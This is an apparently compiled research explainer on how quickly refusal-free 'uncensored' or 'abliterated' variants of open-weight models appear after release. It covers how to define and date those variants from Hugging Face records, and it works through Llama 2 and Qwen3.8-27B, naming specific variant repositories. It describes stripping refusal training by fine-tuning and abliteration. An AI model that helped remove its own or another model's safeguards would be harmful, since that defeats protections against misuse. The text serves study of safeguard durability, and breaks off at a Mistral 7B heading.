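# Has the time from an open-weight release to its first refusal-free variant shrunk since 2023?

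## What exactly is being timed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight language models. These models are usually trained to decline harmful requests, but other people often publish altered versions that no longer decline. Makers of these refusal-free variants tend to label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". The question is how many days pass between a model's release and its first refusal-free variant, and whether that number has fallen since mid-2023.

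The same model can have a lag of two days or three weeks, depending on how "release" and "first" are defined. "Release" can mean two different days for the same model, and "first" depends on whether a half-broken file that forty people downloaded counts.

### Weights and refusals

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Their values determine how the model processes text, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them with the knobs and dials of a machine. Developers set these values in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting pretrained model has absorbed a great deal but converses poorly. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Further training on example conversations and rated answers turns it into a chat model.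 Refusal training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact, which is why people bother to remove it.

Besides refusal training, a developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, screen requests with separate programs, ban users, and fix or withdraw the model overnight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these defences all require control over access, which ends permanently when the weights are published. Refusal training stays in the published model, but AISI judges that anyone who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer can publish a corrected version, but everyone who downloaded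 the old one still has it, and those who want to exploit its faults have the least reason to replace it.

The altered versions are just as hard to recall. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Each had been repackaged 2.4 times on average, mostly as quantized copies, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. The survey counted at least 1,055 producers, the accounts that make refusal-free variants, and 1,011 redistributors, the accounts that repackage them. Only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed. If a producer deletes a variant, copies under unrelated accounts remain, so the first upload is nearly irreversible and its date is worth knowing.

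People remove refusals in two broad ways. Fine-tuning trains the released model further, in this case on data without refusals. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusal without retraining the model.

### Where the clock starts

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows why the starting point needs a rule. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and let people use it the same day through its own servers. The weights came eleven days later: Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported their publication on Hugging Face on 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted them on the day itself, all 1.56 terabytes. (Willison also points out that Moonshot says "open weight" and avoids "open source", since the licence restricts some commercial uses. Only the ability to download and alter the file matters for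 timing.)

Official documents do not use "release" consistently either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, gives 16 July as the day of release and 27 July as the deadline for the "open-weight release". Another possible starting point is the appearance of the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), which was online by 25 July with a countdown and 230 people waiting, before Moonshot had published the weights.

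Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, proposes that release records list four milestones separately: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a particular kind of user can run the model. Among his five examples, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day they were announced. OpenAI released the weights of the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model in 2019.

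The count starts on the day the developer makes the weights public. Fine-tuning and abliteration both alter the weights, so nobody outside the company can begin either before that day. People can coax a hosted model into answering things it should decline, but they do so on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond, and they end up with nothing they could upload. Counting from the announcement would also include the developer's delay in releasing the weights. A Kimi K3 variant uploaded on 30 July would appear 14 days after the announcement but 3 days after the weights, and all the work on the weights would fall within those 3 days.

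An eleven-day preview can still distort the lag, because it gives people time to line up hardware and study the architecture. A model with a preview may therefore show a shorter lag than an equally resistant model released without warning. The rule cannot remove this effect, but recording the hosted date next to the weights date makes it visible.

Commey's fourth milestone is a poor place to start a clock, because it differs for every user. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, to serve Kimi K3. For a hobbyist that day may never come, and for a cloud company it may be the same afternoon. (Whether sheer size also delays the removal of refusals is a separate matter.)

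### What counts as a refusal-free variant

A refusal-free variant is a published derivative that someone made by deliberately removing a model's refusals or deliberately not training refusals in. These are different tasks, but counts often combine them.

In the removal case, someone downloads the finished chat model and removes its refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration. The time this takes is some evidence of how well the developer's refusal training holds up.

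In the other case, someone downloads the pretrained model and fine-tunes it on conversations from which they have removed the refusals. The resulting model answers everything, and users may not notice the difference. But nobody has defeated a safeguard, because the pretrained model never had refusal training. When this variant appears depends on how quickly hobbyists can turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and on whether the developer published the pretrained weights. If the developer publishes only the chat model, nobody can make a variant this way, so the chat model's refusal training looks a little more durable for reasons unrelated to the training.

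Either case ends the interval being timed, because either gives people a model that does not refuse. Where the record allows, each date needs a note of which case it belongs to, because a shift from one kind of work to the other could otherwise look like a change in speed.

The definition does not count the developer's own pretrained model as a derivative, even though it refuses little, because that would give a lag of zero to every developer that publishes one alongside the chat model. It also excludes models that lose refusals by accident, which can happen in ordinary fine-tuning to improve a model's legal knowledge or Portuguese. These models matter for safety, but their makers do not announce the effect, so dating the first one would require testing every upload.

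Surveys reach different totals because they count different things. 10a Labs searched the hub by keyword and by known producer, had a language model classify 17,727 candidate pages, and kept 12,360 as linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471, a little over a quarter, were originals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored, traced family relations (copying, compression, merging, shared training data) through a graph of 17,104 models, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. Michigan Public reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone in the spring of 2026, against about 600 in 2024. A wider definition can make the first variant's date earlier but never later, so a study that counts loosely for 2026 and strictly for 2023 can find a shrinking lag even if the lag has not changed.

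### Where the clock stops

There are two stopping points, and each gives its own lag.

The upload lag is the number of days from the public release of the weights to the first upload of any refusal-free variant. That variant may be a rushed experiment that produces incoherent text, and few people may ever run it. The lag is also only an upper bound on how long removal took, because someone may have removed the refusals earlier and kept the result private.

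The adoption lag is the number of days from the public release of the weights to the upload of the earliest refusal-free variant that later became widely used. The lag ends on the upload date, regardless of when the variant became popular.

A variant counts as widely used if Hugging Face has recorded at least 10,000 total downloads, either on the variant's own page or on the page of a single quantized copy. Copies count because many people run a model only in compressed form, but the date used is still that of the variant the copy was made from. The 10,000 threshold is a convention, chosen to be clearly above ordinary download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which assembled Hugging Face's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or roughly 2,600 per model. The threshold is about four times that average, and the typical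 model gets far fewer downloads than the average because a small number of models account for much of the total.

The two lags can differ. Suppose a developer opens hosted access to a model on 18 February and publishes the weights on 1 March. Three refusal-free variants follow.

| Variant | Uploaded | Days after weights | Downloads by 1 June | Downloads a year after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
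| A, a hurried abliteration | 3 March | 2 | 400 | 900 |
| B, a fine-tune | 10 March | 9 | 6,000 | 11,500 |
| C, a more careful abliteration | 24 March | 23 | 48,000 | 130,000 |

The upload lag is 2 days, based on variant A, which almost nobody used. On 1 June the adoption lag is 23 days, because only variant C has passed 10,000. A year after release, variant B has also passed 10,000, so the model's adoption lag has dropped to 9 days, even though nothing about March has changed.

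The measured adoption lag tends to fall as a model ages, because more variants reach the download threshold and some of them may have appeared earlier than the first to qualify. Models from 2023 have had three years to accumulate downloads, but a model from the summer of 2026 has had only weeks, so its adoption lag will be either missing or longer than its eventual figure. This works against finding that the lag has shrunk. Growth in the hub's traffic would have the opposite effect, since it would make 10,000 downloads easier to reach in 2026 than in 2023. Nobody can say from first principles which effect is larger. Counting only the downloads in, for example, each variant's first ninety days would deal with the problem of age, but it requires a weekly download history, and the one in *Economies of Open Intelligence* stops in August 2025.

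The download counter also has weaknesses. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests for certain files on its own servers, so that a model split into many files isn't counted many times. Each download is therefore a request, which may come from a person or from a script that fetches the same model every night. The total can also fall. In a thread on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported drops in all-time figures, and one reply advised treating them as revisions to the counter whose cause outsiders cannot determine. A variant at 10,300 downloads could therefore lose its status, though one at 60,000 almost certainly could not.

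The counter also misses activity outside Hugging Face. Among 1,643 software projects that 10a Labs found to be using uncensored models, 43 per cent mentioned one particular registry other than Hugging Face in their documentation, while 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Some variants that fail the test surely have many users. The upload lag does not depend on any of this, though it relies more on Hugging Face's dated records, which have their own faults.

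### The other lag: months behind the closed frontier

Reports on open models often cite the capability gap, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This delay is easy to confuse with the ones above, but it is measured in months and starts with the release of another developer's closed model.

AISI's estimate for cyber capability, published in July 2026, is the clearest example. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks, including a 32-step corporate attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then matched each open model to a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February,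 a gap of four months. On the simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and thinks its set-up slightly underrates the open models.

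It is doubtful that the gap is still closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The methods differ, so this does not prove that the gap has widened since July, but it does not support the idea that the gap is steadily narrowing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap in general capability could reach nine months as Chinese labs lose access to chips and to the outputs of Western models.

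For someone who defends a hospital network, the two delays add up. If a closed model gains a new ability to break into systems, an open-weight model matches it after the capability gap, and a version without refusals appears after the upload lag. AISI calls the capability gap a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix the weaknesses the later open model would exploit. Changes in the upload lag are small compared with this gap. If the lag fell from ten days to two, the total wait would shorten by eight days out of four to seven months, or around 5 per cent.

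The shorter delay matters partly because of whom it holds back. Commey's model of release decisions assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards themselves, while the safeguards still deter a share of casual misuse. Casual users can wait for a skilled stranger to publish a stripped version. The upload lag measures that wait, and the adoption lag measures the wait for a version that others found good enough to use. The shorter delay is also the only one that begins after the weights are out, so anyone whose plan starts on release day has days or weeks to work with rather than months. Anthropic's worry about GLM-5.3, as reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), combines the two concerns, strong cyber ability and refusals that others can weaken.

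The sum applies only if the original model refused in the first place. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro refused an occasional task. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still hosted it and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development and offensive operations. For those uses, Kimi K3 did not need a refusal-free variant even before its weights were public.

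## How is the date of the first variant established?

Hugging Face does not record which refusal-free variant of a model came first. Finding the date means identifying the earliest variant among thousands of repositories (a repository is the folder that holds one model's files, description and history) and then working out which day its weights became public. If the search misses the earliest variant, the measured lag after the model's release will be too long. Misdating the right variant can make the lag too long or too short, and an error of one day is half of a two-day lag.

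### Creation dates, commits and file dates

Every repository has a creation date, which is the easiest evidence to collect because the hub's API returns it along with the owner, the tags and the date of the last change. The date proves that someone opened the repository that day, but the repository may have been empty at the time.

Hugging Face stored no creation dates before 2 March 2022, and it gave every older repository that date as a placeholder. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, collected the records of 996,939 repositories in August 2024 and found no earlier creation date, though the hub has models from 2019. This has little effect on a study that starts in July 2023, since a variant could carry the placeholder only if its maker had reused a repository from before that date. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*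 reports that the first 36 uncensored models appeared on 2 March 2022, but this is almost certainly the placeholder, since all 36 share the date and one of them, GPT-J, came out in 2021.

The commit history is better evidence. The hub records each batch of changes to a repository as a commit, with an author, a date, a message and a list of the files that changed. To find out when old repositories had adopted a new file format, Casey and colleagues extracted 17,773 commits from 1,032 repositories, kept the 4,889 that touched model files, and looked at each repository as it stood after each of those commits. The same procedure gives the day on which a variant's weights were added. The "last modified" date is nearly useless for this purpose because people go on editing descriptions for years, and almost three quarters of the commits in the sample touched no model file.

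The first commit that contains complete weights is the best single record of an upload, but its date may not be the date the weights became public. If an owner uploads weights to a private repository on Monday and makes it public on Thursday, the log will show only Monday's date. Owners can also collapse a long log into one new commit, which erases the earlier dates. A commit that someone prepares on their own computer may take its date from that computer's clock.

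Next to each file, the hub also displays the date of the last commit that changed it. This date proves that the file existed in its present form by then, but it proves nothing about earlier versions. Hugging Face's own conversion tool is a common cause of misleading file dates. It rewrites a model's weights in a safer format and proposes adding the new file to the repository. Anyone can trigger it for any public repository, and Casey and colleagues counted 43,596 such proposals. Most owners ignored them. If an owner accepted one, a reader who looks only at the new file will date the model to the conversion, which may be a year after the upload.

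The common mishaps push the measured lag in different directions:

| What happened to the variant's repository | What goes wrong | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Owner opens it before the weights are ready | Creation date too early | Too short |
| Owner uploads in private and publishes later | Creation and commit dates too early | Too short |
| Owner overwrites an old model with a new one | Creation date too early | Too short, sometimes negative |
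| Owner replaces a faulty file | File date too late | Too long |
| Conversion tool adds the same weights again | File date too late | Too long |
| Owner deletes and re-creates it | Creation date and first commit too late | Too long |
| Owner renames it and drops the "uncensored" label | A search by name may miss it | Too long |

Some errors that shorten the lag are easy to spot. If a variant seems to predate its parent, either a date is wrong or the maker had early access to the weights. But if an owner creates a repository two days before uploading a variant that took five days, the creation date gives a believable lag of three days, and the error can be found only by checking the commit log.

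The developer's repository has the same faults, but they distort the lag in the opposite direction. Moonshot created its page for Kimi K3 before it published the weights, so counting from the page's creation date would make the lag too long.

### The tag that names the parent

A variant's date is useful only if its parent model is known. Uploaders can tag the parent, and researchers use these tags to collect a model's descendants automatically. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of open-model adoption, Lambert and Brand (2026) used them to link derivatives to about 1,500 models from the main developers.

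The tag shows only which parent the uploader claims, not whether the derivative refuses anything. Uploaders can add the tag months later, get it wrong or leave it out, and many leave it out. For the most-downloaded models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* used paid, trained annotators to record parentage and other details often missing from the hub's metadata. It treated a model as having no ancestor when the annotators could find no documented parent or the parent was no longer public. That is reasonable for crediting developers with downloads, but for dating, it means that a variant with no tag is missing from its parent's list, and if that variant was the first, the measured lag is too long.

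Lambert and Brand also filtered their list in ways that suit their question but not this one. They kept only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads, and they left out copies repackaged for home computers. The upload lag should count a hurried first attempt even if only four people downloaded it, and a repackaged copy may be the only remaining sign of a variant whose maker has deleted it. Dropping the filters would let in more junk, though, and even with them Lambert and Brand attribute a spike in derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam. A list built from the tag is a good starting point, but someone still has to open each candidate.

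### Searching by name

Producers usually want people to find their variants, so they give them descriptive names. A typical name combines the parent model's name and size, a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and, for a compressed copy, the file format. Readers can often guess the parent, the method and whether the repository holds an original or a copy from the name alone. The description page, or model card, may add a date, test results and an account of what the maker did.

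For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used a program to search repository names, tags and model cards separately for each of 18 markers of uncensored models. He merged the results and retrieved each repository's record, including its creation date. After he removed image generators and other models that don't produce text, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts remained as of 9 September 2025.

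To test whether the labels reflect a real change, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests, written plainly and mostly without tricks, to 20 of the labelled models and five unmodified ones. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0 per cent. (10a Labs, citing the earlier preprint, gives 74.1 per cent for the modified models.) Partial compliance counted as compliance. A language model graded the answers, after matching Sokhansanj's own compliant-or-not judgements on 99.7 per cent of 300 sample answers.

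So labels are usually accurate, at least for the sort of model tested. But the test covered only 20 of 8,608 models, and the selection favoured large models and those from the previous six months. It is therefore weak evidence about obscure uploads from the autumn of 2023, which are likely to include first variants. The markers also included "roleplay", and a model tuned to write fiction may have kept most of its refusals. If a study accepts such a model as the first variant, it will underestimate the lag.

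The more serious problem is that naming habits have changed. The word "abliterated" came into use in 2024, after researchers published work on how models represent refusal, so nobody can find a 2023 variant by searching for it. Makers in 2023 had fewer settled conventions, and nobody has measured how many variants they left unlabelled. If they labelled their work less consistently than later makers, name searches miss more of the early first variants, and the 2023 lags look longer than they were. The lag could then appear to shrink only because labelling became more consistent.

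### Following the family tree

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues tried to identify uncensored models whose names don't reveal that they are uncensored. They built a graph that links each model to the models and datasets it was made from. Besides the 1,218 models labelled as uncensored, they labelled 1,218 as safety-trained and 171 datasets by type, then trained a neural network to predict the remaining labels from each item's description and those of its neighbours. For example, the graph marks one model as uncensored regardless of its name because its maker took a pretrained model without safeguards and trained it on three datasets stripped of refusals and similar content.

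On the labelled models, the graph method was right 98.85 per cent of the time and a plain keyword search 74.18 per cent. The paper also gives recall, the share of true cases a method catches, as 98.86 and 74.18 per cent. These figures don't show that a name search misses a quarter of all variants, because Lin and colleagues chose 866 of their 1,218 uncensored examples from models already tagged "uncensored", which a keyword search could hardly miss. The keyword search's recall also equals its accuracy, as happens when someone averages recall over two classes of equal size. Most of its mistakes were therefore probably safety-trained models whose descriptions happened to contain a search term. How many unlabelled variants a name search misses is still unknown.

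The graph also depends on model names more than it first appears to. Searches for terms such as "uncensored" found 15,732 of its 17,104 models, so the network mostly sorted models already selected by name. The network also needs descriptions and family links, and it missed one Llama 3 derivative with "uncensored" in its name because the model's page had neither.

For dating, the broad definition matters more than the missed cases. Lin and colleagues count any model without adequate safeguards, including pretrained models such as the original Mistral 7B. If the earliest entry on their list were taken as the first variant of Mistral 7B, that entry would be the model itself and the lag would be zero. The network also mislabelled Meta's own Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored, apparently because its page carries a disclaimer about risky output.

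The two methods work best together. Searching by name finds candidates with little effort, and following family links adds some that the name search misses. A person then checks that the earliest candidate is a deliberate derivative of the right parent. Neither study calculated a lag. Both plot new variants by month, which is too coarse to measure a delay of days.

### Copies, archives and news reports

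Evidence from outside the variant's own repository rarely gives the exact day, but the variant's owner can't rewrite it. The most common kind is a repackaged copy. If a compressed copy uploaded on 9 March names the variant it came from, that variant was available by 9 March at the latest. Using the copy's date as the variant's upload date overstates the lag by however many days the redistributor took to post the copy. Copies also appear outside Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the variants they identified had spread to five other platforms.

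Archived records of the hub can date a variant with less guesswork than its commit log. Since early July 2025, Lambert and Brand have run a program that records the download total and other public details of every public model on the hub once a day. A variant's first appearance in those snapshots shows when it became public to within about a day, which a commit log can't do if the model was first uploaded privately. For earlier years, the nearest equivalent is the weekly download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which can place a model's first downloads within a week. However, it leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which reduced the total from 1.88 million models to 851,000. The excluded models must include many failed first attempts.

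Later variants can therefore be dated more reliably than earlier ones. A variant from September 2025 can be dated to the day even if its owner has tampered with everything, while a comparable one from September 2023 may be datable only to within a week, or not at all.

Timestamps on news reports and forum posts precisely record when the report or post was published, which may be later than the release it describes. Reporters date a release by the day they heard of it, by local time or by the day of the announcement, and they seldom notice a refusal-free variant until it has an audience. News reports and forum posts are useful for finding a variant and for setting the latest possible date for its release.

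### What deletion does to the record

A search of Hugging Face finds only the models that are still there. 10a Labs had recorded 936 compressed copies of refusal-free models under an account called Triangle104, which made it the second-largest redistributor in the survey, with 11 per cent of all such copies. After the survey ended, the account's profile and models disappeared. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why, but it says further copies remain elsewhere. It could describe the loss only because it already had a list of the models.

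Triangle104 repackaged other people's variants, so its disappearance probably erased few first variants. It did remove 936 dated copies that could have shown the latest possible release dates of other variants, along with the copies' download counts. A variant that had passed 10,000 downloads only through one of those copies no longer qualifies for the model's adoption lag, which is then measured to a later variant or is missing.

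If the first variant's repository has been deleted, copies can often still show its name, its parent and the latest date it could have been released. An archived snapshot can show the exact day, and an older survey's list can show that it existed. If nobody copied, archived or listed it, the earliest surviving variant is treated as the first.

If the first variant has been deleted, the earliest surviving one is counted instead, which always lengthens the measured lag. This affects old models more because their variants have had longer to disappear. In an invented example, every model gets variants 3, 9 and 20 days after release, and each repository has a one in ten chance of disappearing in any year. After three years, 27 per cent of the repositories are gone, often including a model's first variant. The average measured lag is then 5.1 days for a 2023 model and 3.1 days for a model released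 two months ago. The measured lag falls by two days even though the true lag was three days for both.

Nobody has published the actual rate at which these repositories disappear, so the correction can't be calculated. But both the disappearances and the naming habits make the 2023 lag look longer than it was, so the measured lag should decline slightly even if the true lag has not changed.

### A worked conflict: Qwen3.8-27B

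Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and accounts of its first refusal-free variant disagree. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) dates the weights to 14 August and says that someone had removed the refusals two days later. Another source cites a derivative's repository with a creation date of 12 August, two days before the public release. Both are only leads, because EnGenious' article is on the blog of a company that sells AI audits, and a creation date alone doesn't show what a repository held.

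The release date is easier to establish than the date of the first variant. The GitHub news log of Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, has an entry dated 14 August 2026 announcing that Qwen3.8-27B is available on Hugging Face. The official model card gives only the month. EnGenious gives the time as 15:00 UTC, which is 23:00 in Beijing. That fits *阿里千问正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 stamped 23:20 on 14 August. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) dates the release to Friday, which was the 14th.

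Other outlets gave different dates. 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型*, published the next morning, dates Alibaba's announcement of the release to 15 August. unwire.hk's *阿里巴巴推手提電腦專用 AI 只需 17GB 記憶體 領先 Meta 模型 2.6 倍* (2026) gives 17 August. Counting from unwire.hk's date would put a refusal-free variant two days before the release of its parent model.

The log also shows that Qwen released a different model on 12 August, the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship of the same Qwen3.8 generation. A repository from that day with "Qwen3.8" in its name may be derived from the flagship. Its owner may instead have created it early for the 27B model, which Alibaba had announced on 3 August and whose name was already known, or someone may have had the 27B weights before the public did. The first commit containing weights would distinguish between these explanations. In any case, 12 August can't be the date of the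 first variant, because the public had no 27B weights to alter until the 14th.

The variant's own date is less certain. EnGenious's opening gives the gap as two days, but its timeline has an independent uploader publishing an abliterated version on Saturday 15 August, one day after release, and a compressed version following on the 16th. The timeline is more specific, and it agrees with the uploader's own test results, which EnGenious dates to 15 August. The "two days" may refer to the compressed version, or it may just be loose writing. All of this comes from one blog, and the evidence doesn't include the hub's creation date or commit log for the variant. The best available date is therefore 15 August, with 16 August as a fallback.

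### A rule for dates and error ranges

The rule for dates in the following sections must work whether records are good, bad or missing. All dates are in UTC, because a release late in the evening in California falls on the next day in Beijing.

1. **The release** is the day on which the developer's own notice or commit log shows complete weights in public. Press reports serve only if neither exists.
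2. **The earliest possible date** for a variant is the release day or the day its repository was created, whichever is later.
3. **The latest possible date** is that of the oldest outside trace showing the variant in public: a copy, an archive snapshot or a dated report.
4. **The assigned date** is the first commit with complete weights, if it falls between those limits. Without a commit log, the creation date stands in for it, provided that it isn't earlier than the release. Failing both, the latest possible date has to do.

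The two limits form the error range. If an outside trace predates the repository's creation date, the owner has probably re-created the repository, and the release day becomes the lower limit again. A date based only on secondary reports is provisional. If there is no hub record, copy or report, the date is missing and should not be estimated.

An even earlier variant may have escaped every search, and the limits for a single variant don't account for that possibility. An earlier variant can only shorten the lag, so where nobody has systematically searched a model's derivatives, the lower end of the range is zero.

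Under this rule, Qwen3.8-27B has a provisional upload lag of one day, with a range of zero to two days. If a 2023 model had a lag of three days and a range of zero to seven, its range would include all of Qwen3.8-27B's, so comparing the two would not show that removal had become faster.

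## How long did it take in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 it took about a day. Variants labelled "uncensored" appeared the day after Meta released Llama 2 and the day after Mistral AI released Mistral 7B. Variants that later became popular followed on the second day for Llama 2 and probably on the fifth for Mistral 7B. The evidence for 2024 is much weaker, because the series has firm release dates but no dates for first variants.

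The series covers seven releases of up to about 150 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. It leaves out the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 because its size alone may have delayed a refusal-free variant.

| Model | Weights public | First variant found | Upload lag | First widely used variant | Adoption lag | Method | Record relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
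| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 19 July 2023 | 1 day (0–1) | 20 July 2023 | 2 days, provisional | Fine-tuning | Release: licence. Variants: dated copy and listing; commit log |
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 28 September 2023 | 1 day (0–2) | 2 October 2023 | 5 days, provisional | Fine-tuning | Release: developer's page. Variants: creation date and dated copy; commit log |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 December 2023 | | | | | | Release: developer's download link |
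| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | | | | | | Release: licence |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | | | | | | Release: developer's announcement |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 23 July 2024 | | | | | | Release: licence |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | | | | | | Release: developer's news log |

The brackets give the error range, which starts at zero because nobody has searched all the derivatives of either model. Since the dates don't include hours, a recorded lag of one day could be anything from a few minutes to almost 48 hours.

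Refusal-free variants exist for all five models with empty cells. The cells are empty because the series has no commit log, dated copy or listing for the earliest variant of each model, and the monthly counts in the published surveys are too coarse to date those variants.

Mistral AI posted a download link for Mixtral on 8 December 2023, three days before announcing the model, so the count starts on the 8th.

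### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, according to the licence reproduced in *llama2-uncensored*, a page from Ollama, which makes a tool for running models on personal computers. The model came in three sizes, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a pretrained model and a chat model. Meta asked people to apply before downloading, but this is unlikely to have delayed anyone who knew where to find a copy. *Llama-2-7b-hf* (2023), a listing by the hosting company Featherless, dates another group's copy of the pretrained 7B model to the same day.

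The anchor of the series is georgesung's 7B variant, *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored* (2023), which Ollama credits to George Sung and Jarrad Hope. Its commit log begins on 20 July 2023, the day Sung added the model. He then created a folder named for 19 July and uploaded the record of a training run to it. The 19 July date seems to be Sung's own label rather than an automatic timestamp, because the log shows a placeholder file being added and removed, which suggests he made the folder by hand.

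A 20 July upload fits the other evidence. Sung reports on the Hugging Face model card that training took about 19 hours on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. He can't have started before 18 July, and he must have started by about 5 a.m. on the 20th to upload by the end of that day.

Featherless' listing, *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored* (2023), also gives 20 July, but it is probably not independent evidence. Featherless' dates match the day of the first commit wherever both are known, which suggests that the company takes the hub's creation date. The compressed copy in TheBloke's *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored-GGML* (2023) is better evidence because it comes from a different account. TheBloke, a prolific redistributor, began uploading it on 21 July, so Sung's variant was public by then and its lag is two days, or three at most.

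The log of Sung's variant also lists a copy of the weights that Hugging Face's conversion tool proposed the following March. Dating the variant from that file would give a misleading lag of 253 days.

#### Pretrained or chat?

Sung trained the variant from TheBloke's converted copy of Llama 2 7B, not from Meta's chat model. The "chat" in the variant's name describes what his training produced. Sung's card lists TheBloke's copy as the parent, and that copy has no "chat" in its name. TheBloke kept a separate copy of the chat model, and the log of TheBloke's *Llama-2-7B-Chat-fp16* (2023) begins on 26 July, six days after Sung's upload. The 13B copy whose name matches the parent's is the pretrained model, according to Featherless' *Llama 2 13B fp16* (2023).

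The end date is 20 July either way. But Sung had no safeguard to remove, so the two days he took are not evidence of how well Meta's refusal training resisted removal.

Researchers also stripped Llama 2's chat models in laboratory experiments that year, but altered weights that nobody published do not stop this clock.

#### The earlier upload

Before Sung, a developer called Tap had fine-tuned Llama 2 to make a model named Luna. TheBloke's *Luna-AI-Llama2-Uncensored-GGML* (2023), a set of compressed copies of Luna, has a first commit dated 19 July. Featherless' *Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored* (2023), a listing, gives the same date for Luna itself. This report has no date from Luna's own commit log, so the one-day lag after Llama 2's release is based on the copies and the listing.

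One day is fast, but Tap had much more hardware than Sung. Luna's model card on Hugging Face describes training on over 40,000 long conversations with eight data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each. The Hugging Face log supports this, as it shows that the makers deleted leftover training files, including eight numbered ones of a kind that training software saves once per chip. If one modest chip could train a 7B variant in 19 hours, eight large ones could plausibly do it in an evening.

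Luna may not belong in the count. Its makers call it uncensored, but they don't explain on the model card how they kept refusals out. They trained it on "synthetic outputs", which usually means text from another chatbot, and that text can contain the chatbot's refusals. Without a test, the only evidence for the claim is the model's name and description. If Luna doesn't qualify, Llama 2's upload lag is two days, the same as its adoption lag.

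It is also unclear from the card whether Tap started from the pretrained model or the chat model. If Tap used the chat model and Luna really did stop refusing, then someone had undone Meta's refusal training within a day of the model's release.

#### Which one became widely used?

Sung's variant is the more likely answer, but the evidence comes from Ollama because the series has no all-time Hugging Face total to compare with the 10,000-download threshold. Ollama shows about 1.7 million downloads for its version. That figure combines the 7B model with a 70B one, but even 1 per cent of it would be 17,000. Uptake was also quick, as Ollama was already offering the variant on 1 August, 14 days after Meta's release (*Run Llama 2 uncensored locally*, 2023).

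Luna may also have passed 10,000 downloads. Hugging Face showed 1,144 downloads in a single month, and at that rate Luna would pass 10,000 in about nine months. Its compressed copy has 133 likes, compared with 114 for the compressed copy of Sung's model. If Luna did pass 10,000, its adoption lag is one day.

The 70B variant came later, but no more than 16 days after the release. TheBloke's conversion of it, *llama2_70b_chat_uncensored-GGML* (2023), has commits from 3 August.

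### Mistral 7B

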